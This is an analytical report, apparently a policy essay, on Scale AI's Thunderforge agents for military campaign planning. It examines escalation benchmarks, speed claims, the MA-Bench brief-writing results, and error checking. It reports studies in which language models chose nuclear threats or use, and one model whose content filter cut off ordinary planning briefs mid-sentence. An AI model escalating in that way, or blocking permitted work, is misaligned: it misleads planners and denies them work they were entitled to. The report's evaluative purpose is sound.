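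In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but every model chose actual use less than 2% of the time. This seems hard to reconcile with Payne's results, especially as GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference arises because Payne counted games in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once, and a 2% chance on each of 20 turns would add up to about a 33% chance over a game. The rest probably comes from the setting, because Payne's models were trying to win a continuing contest, while those in the benchmark were advising on a single decision.

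The models also gave different answers to the same question. Across the eight models, all five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent, with all five answers agreeing on 72% of prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

This instability undermines the margin of error in the missile example. Suppose a language model decides how many missiles the enemy fires, and in five attempts it fires four missiles three times and eight missiles twice. A tool that asks once and then runs the battle 1,000 times will report a success rate of either 63% or 39%, each with a margin of error of 3 points. Weighting the two rates by how often the model made each choice gives about 53%, but that average depends on the model's choices, and a real enemy may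 choose differently. The staff would learn more from seeing both results, each next to the enemy decision that produced it. Scale's own researchers, who wrote the benchmark, recommend repeating each question and reporting how often the answers agree, which a planning tool that shows one answer would not do.

Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect than adding dramatic sentences. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Some of the difference may be justified, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, but the benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers for comparison. In one check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Planners at INDOPACOM would want to know what happens if China abandons that policy, and a model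 that assumes it will hold may not show them. The dramatic sentences raised the rate of nuclear choices by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models, so an officer who writes that a nation's survival is at stake may change the simulated decision without meaning to.

Another weakness of the benchmark for planning is that its fixed list of options leaves out mixed ones, such as talks backed by the threat of force. In a small sample of prompts where the researchers let the models reject the list, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions. A staff that wants new ideas from a simulated opponent should let it answer freely and have an officer turn the answer into simulation inputs.

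It is less certain why models escalate than that they do. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that training data is a plausible cause, though they have not tested this. The classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat.

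They also object to calling these experiments wargames. They think wargames exist to study human judgment, so games between models produce data about models. The objection matters less for a planning tool, because a staff that runs a simulation overnight wants to find faults in its plan and may not care whether a person or a model finds them. But it applies fully to any claim about what the enemy will probably do. A staff can learn about a missile defense from the result "failed in 380 of 1,000 runs", but not about Beijing's intentions. Panda and Reddie think language models are better used to help people play, for example by suggesting possible enemy moves or sorting the notes afterwards. An intelligence officer could read ten suggested moves in a few minutes and pick out any the staff had missed.

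### Comparing the software with a human opponent

None of these experiments tested the system Scale is building. In the published accounts, no language model played the enemy inside a physics-based military simulation, and no group of agents tested a theater plan. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the plain models they examined, and Thunderforge's agents have all three. Lamparth and colleagues compared the moves of 2024 models with those of officers playing the same side in the same scenario, but the studies from 2025 and 2026 made no such comparison.

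INDOPACOM and EUCOM could make that comparison themselves. In a staff wargame, an agent and the intelligence officers could each play the same enemy from the same starting information, and planners could judge both sets of moves without knowing which came from the software. The staff could then run both sets through SAFE-SiM to see whether the choice of opponent changes the ranking of the courses of action. If it does, they would know to examine the enemy's moves closely before trusting the percentages.

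The practice battles planned under the Defense Innovation Unit's *All Players* call could supply more human decisions to compare. They would run on the Pentagon's Joint Simulation Environment, which calculates how aircraft, sensors and weapons interact. According to the unit, the part of that system that connects participants cannot yet manage data of mixed classification. Until it can, records of these battles may leave out the most secret weapons, whose effect on a war is also the hardest to guess.

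## Whether agents make planning faster, and whether speed helps

In 2025, INDOPACOM used Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, its annual headquarters exercise, which gave it an early chance to compare agents with its own staff. The only public number for time saved appeared more than a year later, in Scale AI's marketing.

### Pacific Sentry 2025

In Pacific Sentry, the headquarters staff and the component commands, which run the land, sea and air forces in the region, face a simulated enemy. Doing well helps the components get certified as ready for combat. The 2025 exercise had two halves, the first in early April. Shortly before the second, INDOPACOM's Bob Stephenson told Defense One that this was the first time the command had used online AI tools. The next phase would combine Thunderforge's agents and simulations with the command's existing applications. Those included reasoning models, which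 are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering.

His wording suggests that officers used ordinary language models in April and added the agents only for the second half. The only current use he named was assessing courses of action, and he described faster simulations as still to come. Neither he nor Admiral Paparo claimed in that article that the tools had saved time.

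INDOPACOM's June 2025 tabletop exercise with Thunderforge was probably this second half. But the planning chapter of Scale AI's white paper, published seven months later, does not mention the exercise and says only that testing was underway at both commands. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026), written to interest European governments in agents, called such systems "already proven" in US pilots but left the operational evidence to later papers. If INDOPACOM measured how long its planners took, the result may be in a classified review.

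Even a published result would have been hard to interpret, because the exercise is meant to train and certify a staff, and no second staff worked on the same problem without agents. If officers planned faster in the second half than in April, the cause could have been the agents or two months of practice.

### The 36% figure

Scale's number comes from a different source, a test of planning teams. Three public versions of the claim differ on what got faster.

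| Where the claim appears | What became 36% faster | Who tested it | Quality of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale's product page | "Mission and mission analysis" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Scale's sponsored page on Defense One | "Strategic and operational planning time" | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Media Monitor*'s summary of a Breaking Defense item | Mission analysis | An unnamed "leading defense research organization" | Equal to or higher than control groups |

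The speed claim is most believable in its narrowest version, which covers only mission analysis, one of seven planning steps. Scale AI's sponsored page presented the result for that step as a result for planning as a whole. Scale AI's product page, *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, lists the figure without a source, beside other unsourced figures such as an 80% reduction in operators' "cognitive burden".

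Scale paid for the Defense One page, but *Media Monitor* does not say whether Scale also paid for the Breaking Defense item. That item reads as marketing, but it claims that someone outside Scale ran the test, with control groups and some judgment of quality. The eBook, which Defense One offers to readers who register, may name the tester.

The source can't be *MA-Bench*, which includes no briefs written by people. The test report itself does not seem to be public. Before relying on the number, a reader would need to know:

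- which organization ran the test, who paid for it and who chose the task;
- how many teams took part, how many officers each had, and whether the organizers assigned them at random;
- whether the teams used Thunderforge or another Scale product, and which language models ran inside it;
- whether the control teams had a chat assistant, since any staff can now get one through GenAI.mil;
- whether the clock included loading documents, writing instructions for the agents and checking what they produced;
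- who scored the quality, whether the scorers knew which teams had agents, and whether they counted serious errors separately.

The number of teams matters because one team's time can shift the average of a small group. Suppose three control teams take 20, 25 and 30 hours, and three teams with agents take 12, 16 and 20. The averages are 25 and 16 hours, a saving of 36%. If the slowest control team had finished in 21 hours, the saving would have been about 27%, even though the teams with agents took just as long.

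The phrase "36% faster" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the work took 36% less time, cutting 25 hours to 16, or that teams worked at 1.36 times the normal speed, cutting 25 hours to about 18.4, a saving of only 26%. The sponsored page describes a cut in time, but it misstates what the test covered.

A government demonstration could settle some of these questions. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network, which works on campaign planning. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the department missed that deadline and has not commented on the projects' status.

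### A test with published times

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a smaller experiment run by the Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students did a mission analysis by the usual method, while two others did the same task with agents they had built on a Palantir platform. One agent read all the documents and drafted the lists of tasks, facts and risks. Another handled only intelligence, a third combined their work into a mission statement and timeline, and a fourth wrote the briefing.

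The 14 students took about five hours. The pair took two hours, 60% less, spending one hour setting up the agents and one generating the products. In total labor, that is roughly 70 person-hours for the students and four for the pair. The pair could also reuse their agents next time, which would save most of the setup hour.

The agents' brief was less complete than the human one. The article rated it 60% equivalent, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could describe but not draw. It also lacked the risk assessments commanders need before making a choice, because the instructions had not asked for them properly. The article does not say how long officers would have needed to draw the maps, add the risks and check the rest, so the real saving is less than three hours by an unknown amount.

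The rating is also flawed because it measured how closely the agents' brief matched the human one, so a mistake by the 14 students would count as the right answer. According to the article, the agents' mission statement was clearer than the students', but the rating couldn't give them credit for that. The trial had only one team on each side, so it makes a large time saving on text-heavy work plausible but doesn't show how large the saving would be on a real staff.

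### Planning is too slow for modern war

Supporters of Thunderforge argue that planning is too slow for modern war, that agents shorten it, that shorter planning gives better decisions, and that an opponent who sees this will hesitate to attack. They rarely set out all four steps together.

On the day of the award, Bryce Goodman of the DIU said that decades-old technology and methods had created a mismatch between the speed of war and the US ability to respond, Breaking Defense reported. Scale argues that technology changes during the months a staff spends on a plan, as it did when small drones spread through Ukraine, and that much of the plan no longer applies once an opponent attacks in an unexpected way. Tadross and Jonker add that in a war with China the United States might not have even two days.

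CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* also calls the present staff system too slow. It adds that a large central staff is an easy target, because China plans to disrupt US headquarters with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles. That would be a reason to have smaller staffs even if planning speed made no difference.

The claim conflates peacetime and crisis planning. A staff may take two years to write an operation plan because no war is under way, and the plan gives it something to adapt when one starts. Scale's white paper itself describes crisis planning as a faster procedure that draws on existing concepts. The useful measure is therefore how long a staff takes to revise a plan after a surprise. Scale says even small adjustments can take months, which is plausible for a plan with dozens of linked annexes, but it offers no measurements.

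Carrying out a plan also takes time. In the island relief example, the ship needs two days to load and five to sail, however quickly the staff works.

### Agents shorten it

Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up one part of a computer's work shortens the whole job only in proportion to that part's share of the time. The same applies to a planning staff. If mission analysis takes a quarter of the schedule and agents cut that time by 36%, the whole schedule shrinks by 9% (0.25 × 0.36). Even if agents did mission analysis instantly, the schedule would shrink by only 25%.

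A fictional 40-week schedule shows what else would have to change. The shares are invented, since no public source measures them.

| Stage | Weeks without agents | Agents cut mission analysis by 36% | Agents cut all staff work by 36% | The same, plus three weeks of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | 10 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Courses of action and wargaming | 12 | 12 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
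| Writing the plan | 8 | 8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Checking the agents' work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Reviews, coordination and approval | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **40** | **36.4** | **29.2** | **32.2** |
| **Saving** | | **9%** | **27%** | **about 20%** |

Agents would have to save 14.4 weeks to shorten the whole schedule by the 36% given on Scale's sponsored page. If the ten weeks of reviews and approval stayed the same, the other work would have to shrink by almost half, not counting any time spent checking the agents' output.

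Checking has its own row because agents create this work. An officer who receives a port estimate, for example, has to find out where its numbers came from. If agents speed up only mission analysis, more than 3.6 extra weeks of checking would make the schedule longer than before. The 36% may already include that work, so readers need to know when the testers stopped timing.

Agents do little to shorten the time a plan spends waiting for approval. Finishing a draft early doesn't make senior officials available sooner, and agents that produce more options may give reviewers more to discuss. Planning alongside allies adds to the difficulty for EUCOM. *The Agentic Coalition* describes NATO headquarters reconciling, often by hand, information that each country releases under its own restrictions. Agents might help prepare a version of a report that an ally may read, but they cannot consent on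 the ally's behalf.

The simple calculation can also understate the benefit. Staffs repeat mission analysis whenever an assumption fails, so it may take up more of the schedule than a single pass would. An agent that finds an outdated port survey in week three could save the staff from rebuilding every option in week twenty. This saving comes from better work, so a test that times a single mission analysis would not measure it.

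Agents might help more with short cycles that repeat. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines the decades-old 72-hour timeline commands use to plan each day's air sorties. It argues that AI tools could give the military a chance to revisit that timeline without losing quality or human judgment. This is a proposal based on a case study, not a result, but saving a day in a cycle that starts again every morning would matter more than saving a day in a two-year plan.

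Scale now puts less weight on faster staff work than its advertising does. According to *The Agentic Coalition*, the near-term advantage is in wargaming and simulation, and writing is rarely the main bottleneck in military operations. According to the Breaking Defense item, agents can build a simulation scenario in hours that would take specialists weeks to code. If that is right, many staffs could run simulations they now skip in a crisis, so their plans would be better tested but would take no less time to produce. In *Agentic Warfare*, Tadross and Jonker (June 2026) wrote that the Pentagon still has to learn where AI adds value in planning "and where it does not".

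### Shorter planning gives better decisions

When a staff finishes planning early, it can spend the saved time thinking further or its commander can decide sooner, but the same hour can't be used for both. Supporters usually assume the staff keeps thinking when they discuss the quality of plans. Breaking Defense described the attraction of such tools as giving people at headquarters more time to think, and Small Wars Journal expects more iterations, deeper analysis and less tired officers. But supporters assume the commander decides sooner when they discuss outpacing an enemy.

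Speed also helps regardless of how anyone uses the time it saves, because a rough plan that fits the current situation can be better than a good plan that is out of date. Officers in the Belfer Center article point out that militaries have lost battles and wars because they adapted too slowly.

The main objection to faster planning is that some of the time spent planning is useful. When officers from different sections argue, they bring out conflicts that no document states. Small Wars Journal acknowledges that a coherent text from an agent may hide unresolved priorities that a human staff would have exposed through debate. It answers that careful human checking preserves this useful friction. But careful checking uses up some of the time saved. In the fictional Cuba crisis, officers in a hurry might accept an agent's neat list of tasks without noticing that two of them conflict. *The Agentic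 Coalition* calls this danger "wrong influence", meaning recommendations that shorten deliberation or draw attention away from what matters.

Tadross and Jonker compare the advantage to a chess game in which one side makes three moves for each of the other's. Unlike a chess move, a plan changes nothing until forces carry it out. If a staff revises its plan three times while the refueling aircraft are still in the air, it has moved those aircraft only once but has given its subordinate headquarters three sets of orders to absorb. The comparison fits better when a message is enough to make the change, such as pointing a drone at a new area.

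The 2026 war with Iran is a rough test of whether a faster tempo brings results. War on the Rocks reports that the US campaign opened at more than twice the tempo of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. On 25 September, almost seven months after the first strikes, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said on ChinaTalk's defense podcast *WarTalk* that two aircraft carriers and about sixteen destroyers were still there. Fast targeting did not bring the war to a quick end. Political leaders chose the war and its aims, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the planning, but faster staff work can't change those choices either.

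### An opponent who sees this is deterred

Scale calls the last step "deterrence by decision advantage". In its view, an enemy will expect an attack to fail if it knows US forces can see clearly, change plans quickly and coordinate thousands of units. Paparo connected AI with deterrence more cautiously. Speaking to an Army audience in May 2025, he called for the best AI tools and also said that deterrence rests on "real, credible combat power", Defense One reported.

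An opponent can count combat power, such as carriers photographed by satellite, but a staff's planning speed is hidden on classified networks. An opponent might infer that speed from exercises or from another war, but a command that demonstrated it openly would also reveal how its system works. The opponent might also think it could defeat the agents. According to Scale's white paper, China has developed methods of "counter-AI warfare" that use decoys and false signatures, and a government that trusts those methods has less reason to fear a headquarters that depends on AI.

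Clark also estimated on a podcast that about 40% of the US Navy's ships at sea were in the Middle East, and joked that Paparo had nothing to fight with, which is an exaggeration. Still, if a plan for defending Taiwan needs ships that are in the Gulf, a staff gains little by producing it in a day.

The white paper also reports that China is building an AI "command brain" to shorten its own decisions. Scale treats this as a reason to hurry, but it also weakens the promise of an advantage, because being faster deters only while the other side is slower. If both sides speed up equally, neither gains a lead and both have less time to correct a mistake. Suppose a false report of a missile launch takes 12 hours to disprove. If each side needs 48 hours to prepare a response, the error is discovered before anyone moves, but if each needs only six hours, both may already have forces moving.

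*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, with the office of NATO's chief scientist, supports part of this worry. It finds that the speed and opacity of military AI leave more room for misperception and miscalculation. It also finds that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, which depends on the damage and casualties an attack causes. These conclusions are informed opinion about hypothetical wars, based on interviews, a workshop and invented scenarios.

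Faster planning could also help prevent a war. A commander with only one finished option in a crisis may use it because it is ready. *The Agentic Coalition* predicts that planning agents will test a broad range of responses to pressure short of open war, including some without force, and this wider choice could make escalation less likely. To get this benefit, a command could have agents prepare options early and keep the same amount of time for the decision. That would mean giving up one claimed advantage of speed, that the United States could act before its opponent.

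## Errors in plans that language models draft

Bryce Goodman gives the example of a plan that sends a warship through Australia. According to the IEEE Spectrum article that beSpacific excerpted, such a plan seems thoughtful until someone questions the reasoning and finds no real logical coherence. The example is an illustration, and there is no public report of Thunderforge's agents producing such a route. Anyone with a map can catch that error, but an officer would have more trouble with an equally competent-looking plan that sends the ship by a sensible route to a port that its fuel tanker left two days earlier.

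### Five kinds of error

The simplest error is a false fact. A draft might give a port's unloading rate as 3,000 tons a day when the survey it cites gives 1,000. A program can catch this by comparing each number and name in the draft with the cited document. Changes in the degree of confidence are harder to catch this way, such as when the source says "probably" and the draft says "is".

A plan can also break a physical or logistical limit. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that write attack plans, lists conflicting actions, overused resources and impossible maneuvers among the mistakes language models make when a task has many constraints. For example, a draft might assign the same refueling aircraft to two missions at the same hour. Ordinary software without any AI finds such errors well, but it needs the plan as a table of units, places and times, because no program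 can check a sentence such as "tankers will move forward early".

Unstated assumptions are harder to find because no sentence in the draft is wrong. A plan may need an ally to open its airfields but never mention the ally. To find such assumptions, a planner can list what must be true for each part of the plan to succeed, then look for a source for each item. Sensitivity analysis helps once an assumption is on the list.

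A draft can also state correct facts that don't support its conclusion. Suppose a draft recommends the northern route because enemy submarines are in the south. A planner can test that reason by moving the submarines to the north in the input and running the agent again. If the recommendation stays the same, the submarines probably had little to do with it. Asking the model to explain its recommendation is a weaker test, because the same model writes the explanation.

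Finally, the data may be out of date or missing. In the island relief example, a January survey described a pier that a June cyclone might have wrecked. Software can flag any source older than the last event that could have made it outdated. That check can't find missing documents, so the staff also needs a fixed list of inputs that every plan requires, such as fuel stocks and permission to fly over neighboring countries. Gaps are likely because the data planners need is spread across many incompatible systems, according to Breaking Defense.

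### What MA-Bench measured

The most detailed public test of these errors is the October 2026 benchmark *MA-Bench*, in which language models write mission analysis briefs for ten fictional crises. For each crisis, planning experts wrote ten to twelve documents and a list of 74 to 170 pass-or-fail requirements, 1,257 in all. About a third of the requirements cover information stated outright in a single document. Another third depend on facts from several places, and the rest on a judgment that appears in no document.

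The experts also weighted the requirements. A critical one is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a useful detail 2. About one in eight requirements describes a mistake, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and subtracts 5 or 9 points if the brief makes it. The score is the points earned minus the penalties, divided by the points available. If 16 points were available, a brief that earned them all but made one 9-point mistake would score 7 ÷ 16, or 0.44.

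Each of the twenty models tested received the whole packet in a single prompt, had no tools, and wrote at least three briefs per crisis. The software cut off briefs at 3,000 words, roughly the length of a real staff brief.

| Model | Requirements judged correct | Weighted score | Wrong moves per brief (critical ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62% | 0.574 | 3.5 (1.8) |
| Grok 4.6 | 58% | 0.540 | 4.1 (2.0) |
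| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 0.514 | 4.0 (2.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 0.485 | 3.1 (1.4) |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 0.481 | 5.0 (2.7) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 0.428 | 4.9 (2.5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 0.340 | 5.0 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38% | 0.302 | 4.5 (2.1) |

With only ten crises, each weighted score has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, so the order of neighboring models means little. The top model comes from Meta, which owns 49% of Scale, but a second grading model, from Google, produced nearly the same ranking. Scale's researchers also released the packets, requirements and graded briefs for others to check.

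The models met 58% of the requirements stated in the documents, 49% of those that combined several facts and 33% of those that needed inference. Among the parts of the brief, they did best on the limits the command must respect (72%) and the higher headquarters' mission (66%). They did worst on what the commander still needs to know before deciding (31%), the points at which a decision will be due (38%), and the objectives and the criteria for comparing courses of action (39%). They reached only 41% on force and resource analysis, a poor sign for Thunderforge, whose first named uses include allocating resources across a theater.

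Most failures were omissions. In one crisis, the packet lists seven partner governments in a table. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the paragraph containing that table three times but mentioned only "willing regional partners". An officer who checked the citations would have found them all correct but still not known which embassies to call. Another brief by the same model on the same crisis named all seven, so the model could do this within the word limit but did not do so consistently.

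By the researchers' count, at least 60% of the missed requirements were absent from the brief, and under 2% contained something incorrect or unsupported. The second figure doesn't show that the models rarely hallucinate, because the grader saw the brief and the requirements but not the packet. An invented fuel figure would not lower the score unless a requirement covered it. The listed mistakes are a better guide. They appeared in 27% of the places where they could have, and in 44% of such places in the section on known facts, where a staff would least expect to find an unconfirmed report.

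The grader was a language model, GPT-5.6. To check it, four trained planners graded 190 of the same items. Where the planners had a majority, the model matched it 78% of the time, and it agreed with individual planners about as well as they agreed with each other. But the planners often disagreed with each other, and they differed widely from the model on the listed mistakes. Taken at face value, the planners' grades show the most serious mistakes in 9% of the cases they checked, and the model's grades show them in 45%. The researchers attribute this to confusing wording, since "pass" on these items means that the mistake is present. They corrected thirteen of the items before the main test, but the count of wrong moves per brief is still less certain than the count of omissions.

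The word limit explains some of the omissions. Without the limit, the average score rose by about 0.1, and Claude Opus 5 went from third place to first with a score of 0.699. GPT-6 Astra's score also rose, but its briefs tripled in length to about 7,000 words. Telling the models to reason for longer changed little.

A theater staff can phone a port, question an intelligence officer or ask headquarters what an order means, while the models had one fixed packet and one attempt. The models also did only one of the seven planning steps. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so nobody knows whether officers with the same packet and word limit would score 60% or 90%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues designed the scoring to work for any system that produces a brief, including a group of agents, but they report no score for Thunderforge.

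### Plans tested in simulation

A written test can't show whether a plan would work. Researchers have measured whether plans work mostly in puzzles and games, where a program can judge the result. In an older test recounted by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 34% of problems that required stacking blocks in a given order.

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Zhengzhou University in China, used a simulator closer to combat, in which bombers and fighters attack a command center behind layers of air defense. One agent proposes routes, another estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and time, and a third writes timed orders for every aircraft. A conventional program then checks the orders against fixed rules on resources, timing and logic. If the orders break a rule, the program reports the violation and the planning agent repairs that part.

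Plans from the whole system succeeded in 86% of runs, against 72% for a single model that wrote the plan in one step. The researchers report this as a 19.4% improvement, which is the 14-point gain divided by 72. Average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33. If each figure comes from the 100 runs listed in the paper's appendix, the margin of error on the 14-point gain is about 11 points either way, so the true gain could be small.

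The gain can't be attributed to the checking program, because the comparison also added three agents and the researchers never tested the system with only the checker removed. They did remove each agent in turn. Without the agent that proposes routes, success fell to 65%, below the single model's 72%, so adding agents doesn't guarantee a better plan.

This comparison also used the simplest of the three opponents. Against a harder one, which predicts where the aircraft will fly, the system's plans succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next best planner.

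The study gives better evidence on whether reading a plan can replace simulating it. A language model ranked seven plans from their text, human experts ranked them by judgment, and the simulator ranked them by results. The language model correctly picked the best plan, but it gave fourth place to a plan that suffered severe losses and came sixth in the simulator. The experts also ranked that plan sixth, and their ranking differed from the simulator's only in swapping the top two plans. With only seven plans, the study shows that a plan can read well and fail, but not how often this happens.

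The setting is far smaller than a theater of operations. The map is flat, and a battle lasts at most 20 seconds of simulated time. There are no allies or ports, and the aircraft follow their orders without adjusting to what happens. A command would plan weeks of operations, where the main question may be whether the fuel arrives.

An earlier US Army experiment, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In it, GPT-4 models wrote courses of action for a river crossing in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross four bridges and destroy seventeen enemy units that mostly defended fixed positions. The models received the positions of every unit on both sides, which no real staff has. They gave each unit one order at the start and couldn't change it.

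Each version of the system drafted five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert who played the game in real time. That version had received two rounds of fixed human advice, which included sending both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft and splitting the ground force to attack the artillery, so some of the tactical judgment came from people. The system's plans also lost more friendly units than the expert did. The scores partly obscured these losses because getting a unit across a bridge added 10 points and losing one subtracted 10, though a real commander would hardly treat the two as equal.

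The system produced a plan in seconds, while the best earlier AI method for the same scenario needed 112,000 practice battles for training. Such speed made planning with language models look promising in 2024. However, a theater staff plans against an opponent that moves, and it doesn't know where every enemy unit is.

### How small errors add up

An agent that drafts a plan takes many steps, such as looking up a port's depth, converting a distance or assigning a ship. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 50 steps are all right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. A small change in reliability has a large effect:

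| Chance that one step is right | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

The 36% isn't the chance that the plan works, because a plan can work despite several small mistakes, and a wrong number of tents matters less than a wrong port. No public figure exists for Thunderforge, so the 98% isn't a measurement of it. The calculation shows why a tool that performs well on single questions can produce long documents that nearly always contain an error.

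Checking an agent's work keeps errors from accumulating. Suppose an agent gets 2% of steps wrong, so that its chance of getting 50 steps right is 36%. If a program checked every step, caught 90% of the wrong ones and made the agent repeat each rejected step until it passed, only about 0.2% of finished steps would be wrong, and the chance that all 50 are right would rise to about 90%. The agent would redo only about one step in 50. Huang and colleagues' system uses this kind of check, but on the whole set of orders instead of each step.

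Retrying without a check does little good, because the agent can't tell which steps to repeat. The check needs information the agent didn't make up, such as a map or a current fuel record. A model that reviews its own draft using only the draft has little to compare it with.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but in planning they often aren't. Suppose half of the errors in the 2% rate come from mistakes in source documents that the checking program also reads. The program will approve those errors every time, so the chance that all 50 steps are right rises only to a little under 60%, however many times the agent repeats its work.

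Dependence between steps can also make the first calculation overstate the chance of an error. If all 50 steps rely on a single port survey and nothing else can go wrong, a 98% chance that the survey is right gives the plan a 98% chance of containing no error. But if the survey is wrong, every part of the plan is wrong in the same direction, so the parts agree with each other and a search for contradictions won't reveal the error.

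Errors can also spread from one step to later ones, as when an agent records an assumption as a fact in mission analysis. The later steps may follow correctly from that assumption, so rechecking them could miss the error, and the staff would have to trace the claim back to its source.

The *MA-Bench* results suggest that a second model from another company would be only a partly independent check on the first. All sixteen main models did worse on requirements that needed inference than on those stated in a document, and omissions made up 54% to 66% of each model's failures. Models that do poorly on the same kinds of task will probably miss some of the same things. The paper doesn't report how often two models missed the same requirement, but anyone could count this from the graded briefs its researchers released.

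### The remedies claimed for Thunderforge

Scale AI's product page, *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, says that its systems cite their data sources and that the company "continuously tests, red-teams, benchmarks, and certifies" the AI. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The page covers all of Scale's defense products and gives no error rates or names of outside testers. For Thunderforge, Scale also relies on running plans through simulations.

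Source citation is the easiest of these to verify, because an officer can open the document. It works best against false facts and doesn't reveal omissions, as the brief with seven unnamed partners showed. A citation can also point to a real paragraph that doesn't support the claim, so software should display the passage next to the claim, not just a document number.

Simulations are good at catching plans that exceed physical limits, but not at catching errors in their own inputs. Breaking Defense (2025) describes GenWar, a system from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in which a chatbot turns a request in plain English into inputs for the AFSIM simulation in minutes instead of months. The chatbot can hallucinate, but a conventional program could catch many of its mistakes by comparing the units and times in the input file with those in the plan.

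A simulation also tests a plan only against the simulated opponent. In Huang and colleagues' easier battles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans succeeded 59% of the time against the simplest defender and 100% of the time against GLM-5, a general-purpose language model. The GLM-5 results seem to come from only a dozen or so runs, but a staff that saw a 100% success rate would want to know which defender the plans had faced.

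Scale tests the agents it builds and has helped to write the Pentagon's tests for similar products, which raises the question of who checks its work. The Washington Times reported that Scale partnered with the Pentagon in 2024 to test and evaluate AI systems. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, said his team was helping to build the benchmark tests that the Defense Department would use to examine language models. *MA-Bench* is also largely Scale's work.

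The benchmark is some evidence that Scale's researchers can test strictly, since a vendor trying only to impress customers would be unlikely to publish a test on which the best model gets 62%. But it tests other companies' models, and low scores for them don't hurt Scale, which sells software meant to make such models more reliable. No outside body has published an error rate for plans that Thunderforge's agents drafted or reviewed. The government may have such figures, because the officials running the prototype must eventually state in writing whether it met its goals.

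An independent test could be simple. Planners with no connection to the project could write packets and plant known errors in them, such as a survey that a storm has made out of date or a tanker booked twice. They would then count how many errors the agents caught, how many they repeated and how many new ones they introduced. To keep the test fair, Scale shouldn't see the packets beforehand. It would take a separate test to find out whether officers notice the errors that remain.

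### When the underlying model changes

Test results apply to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and documents. In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace the model in many systems at once. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the company. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Maven Smart System had switched months earlier.

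It isn't public whether any of Thunderforge's agents ran on Claude. But Thunderforge uses a range of models, and Scale advertises agents that can run on "whichever model comes next", so the same problem will arise there sooner or later.

Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. He also said the models "each have different attributes depending on the mission". These differences are a good reason to retest, because user preference and speed don't show whether a model treats an unconfirmed report as fact.

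The *MA-Bench* results show that a headquarters comparing models only by overall score could switch to one that makes more mistakes without noticing. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same weighted score, 0.485 and 0.481, but Kimi K3 made 5.0 wrong moves per brief against Astra's 3.1, and nearly twice as many critical ones.

Models can also write briefs that are too long. Astra kept every brief under the 3,000-word limit, but Claude Opus 5 exceeded it in 27 of 30, and the software cut the text past the limit. A planning tool with a fixed limit could lose the end of a brief after switching to a model that writes more, whatever that part covered.

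Claude Fable 5.1's content filter, which blocks answers its developer considers dangerous, cut off nine of its 50 briefs mid-sentence without explanation. All nine were on two of the ten crises, and they included every brief on one of those two. Excluding the nine, the model scored 0.510, about the same as Claude Opus 5. A staff that tested it only on the other eight crises would have judged it a good planning model and discovered the filter problem only when a real crisis resembled one of the other two.

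Replacing the model can also disrupt parts of the system that nobody changed. Engineers adjust an agent's instructions to correct one model's tendencies, and the same instructions may make another model overcautious or too brief. A checking program built around the old model's typical mistakes may miss the new one's. The logistics agent may phrase its warnings differently, and the coordinator that summarizes them may leave them out.

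A retest would run the old and new versions on the same packets with the same planted errors, and compare omissions, wrong moves, refusals and length as well as the total score. It would need more than ten packets, since a real decline could fall within a margin of 0.08. Suppliers also update models without renaming them, so a command would need to know exactly which version it is running.

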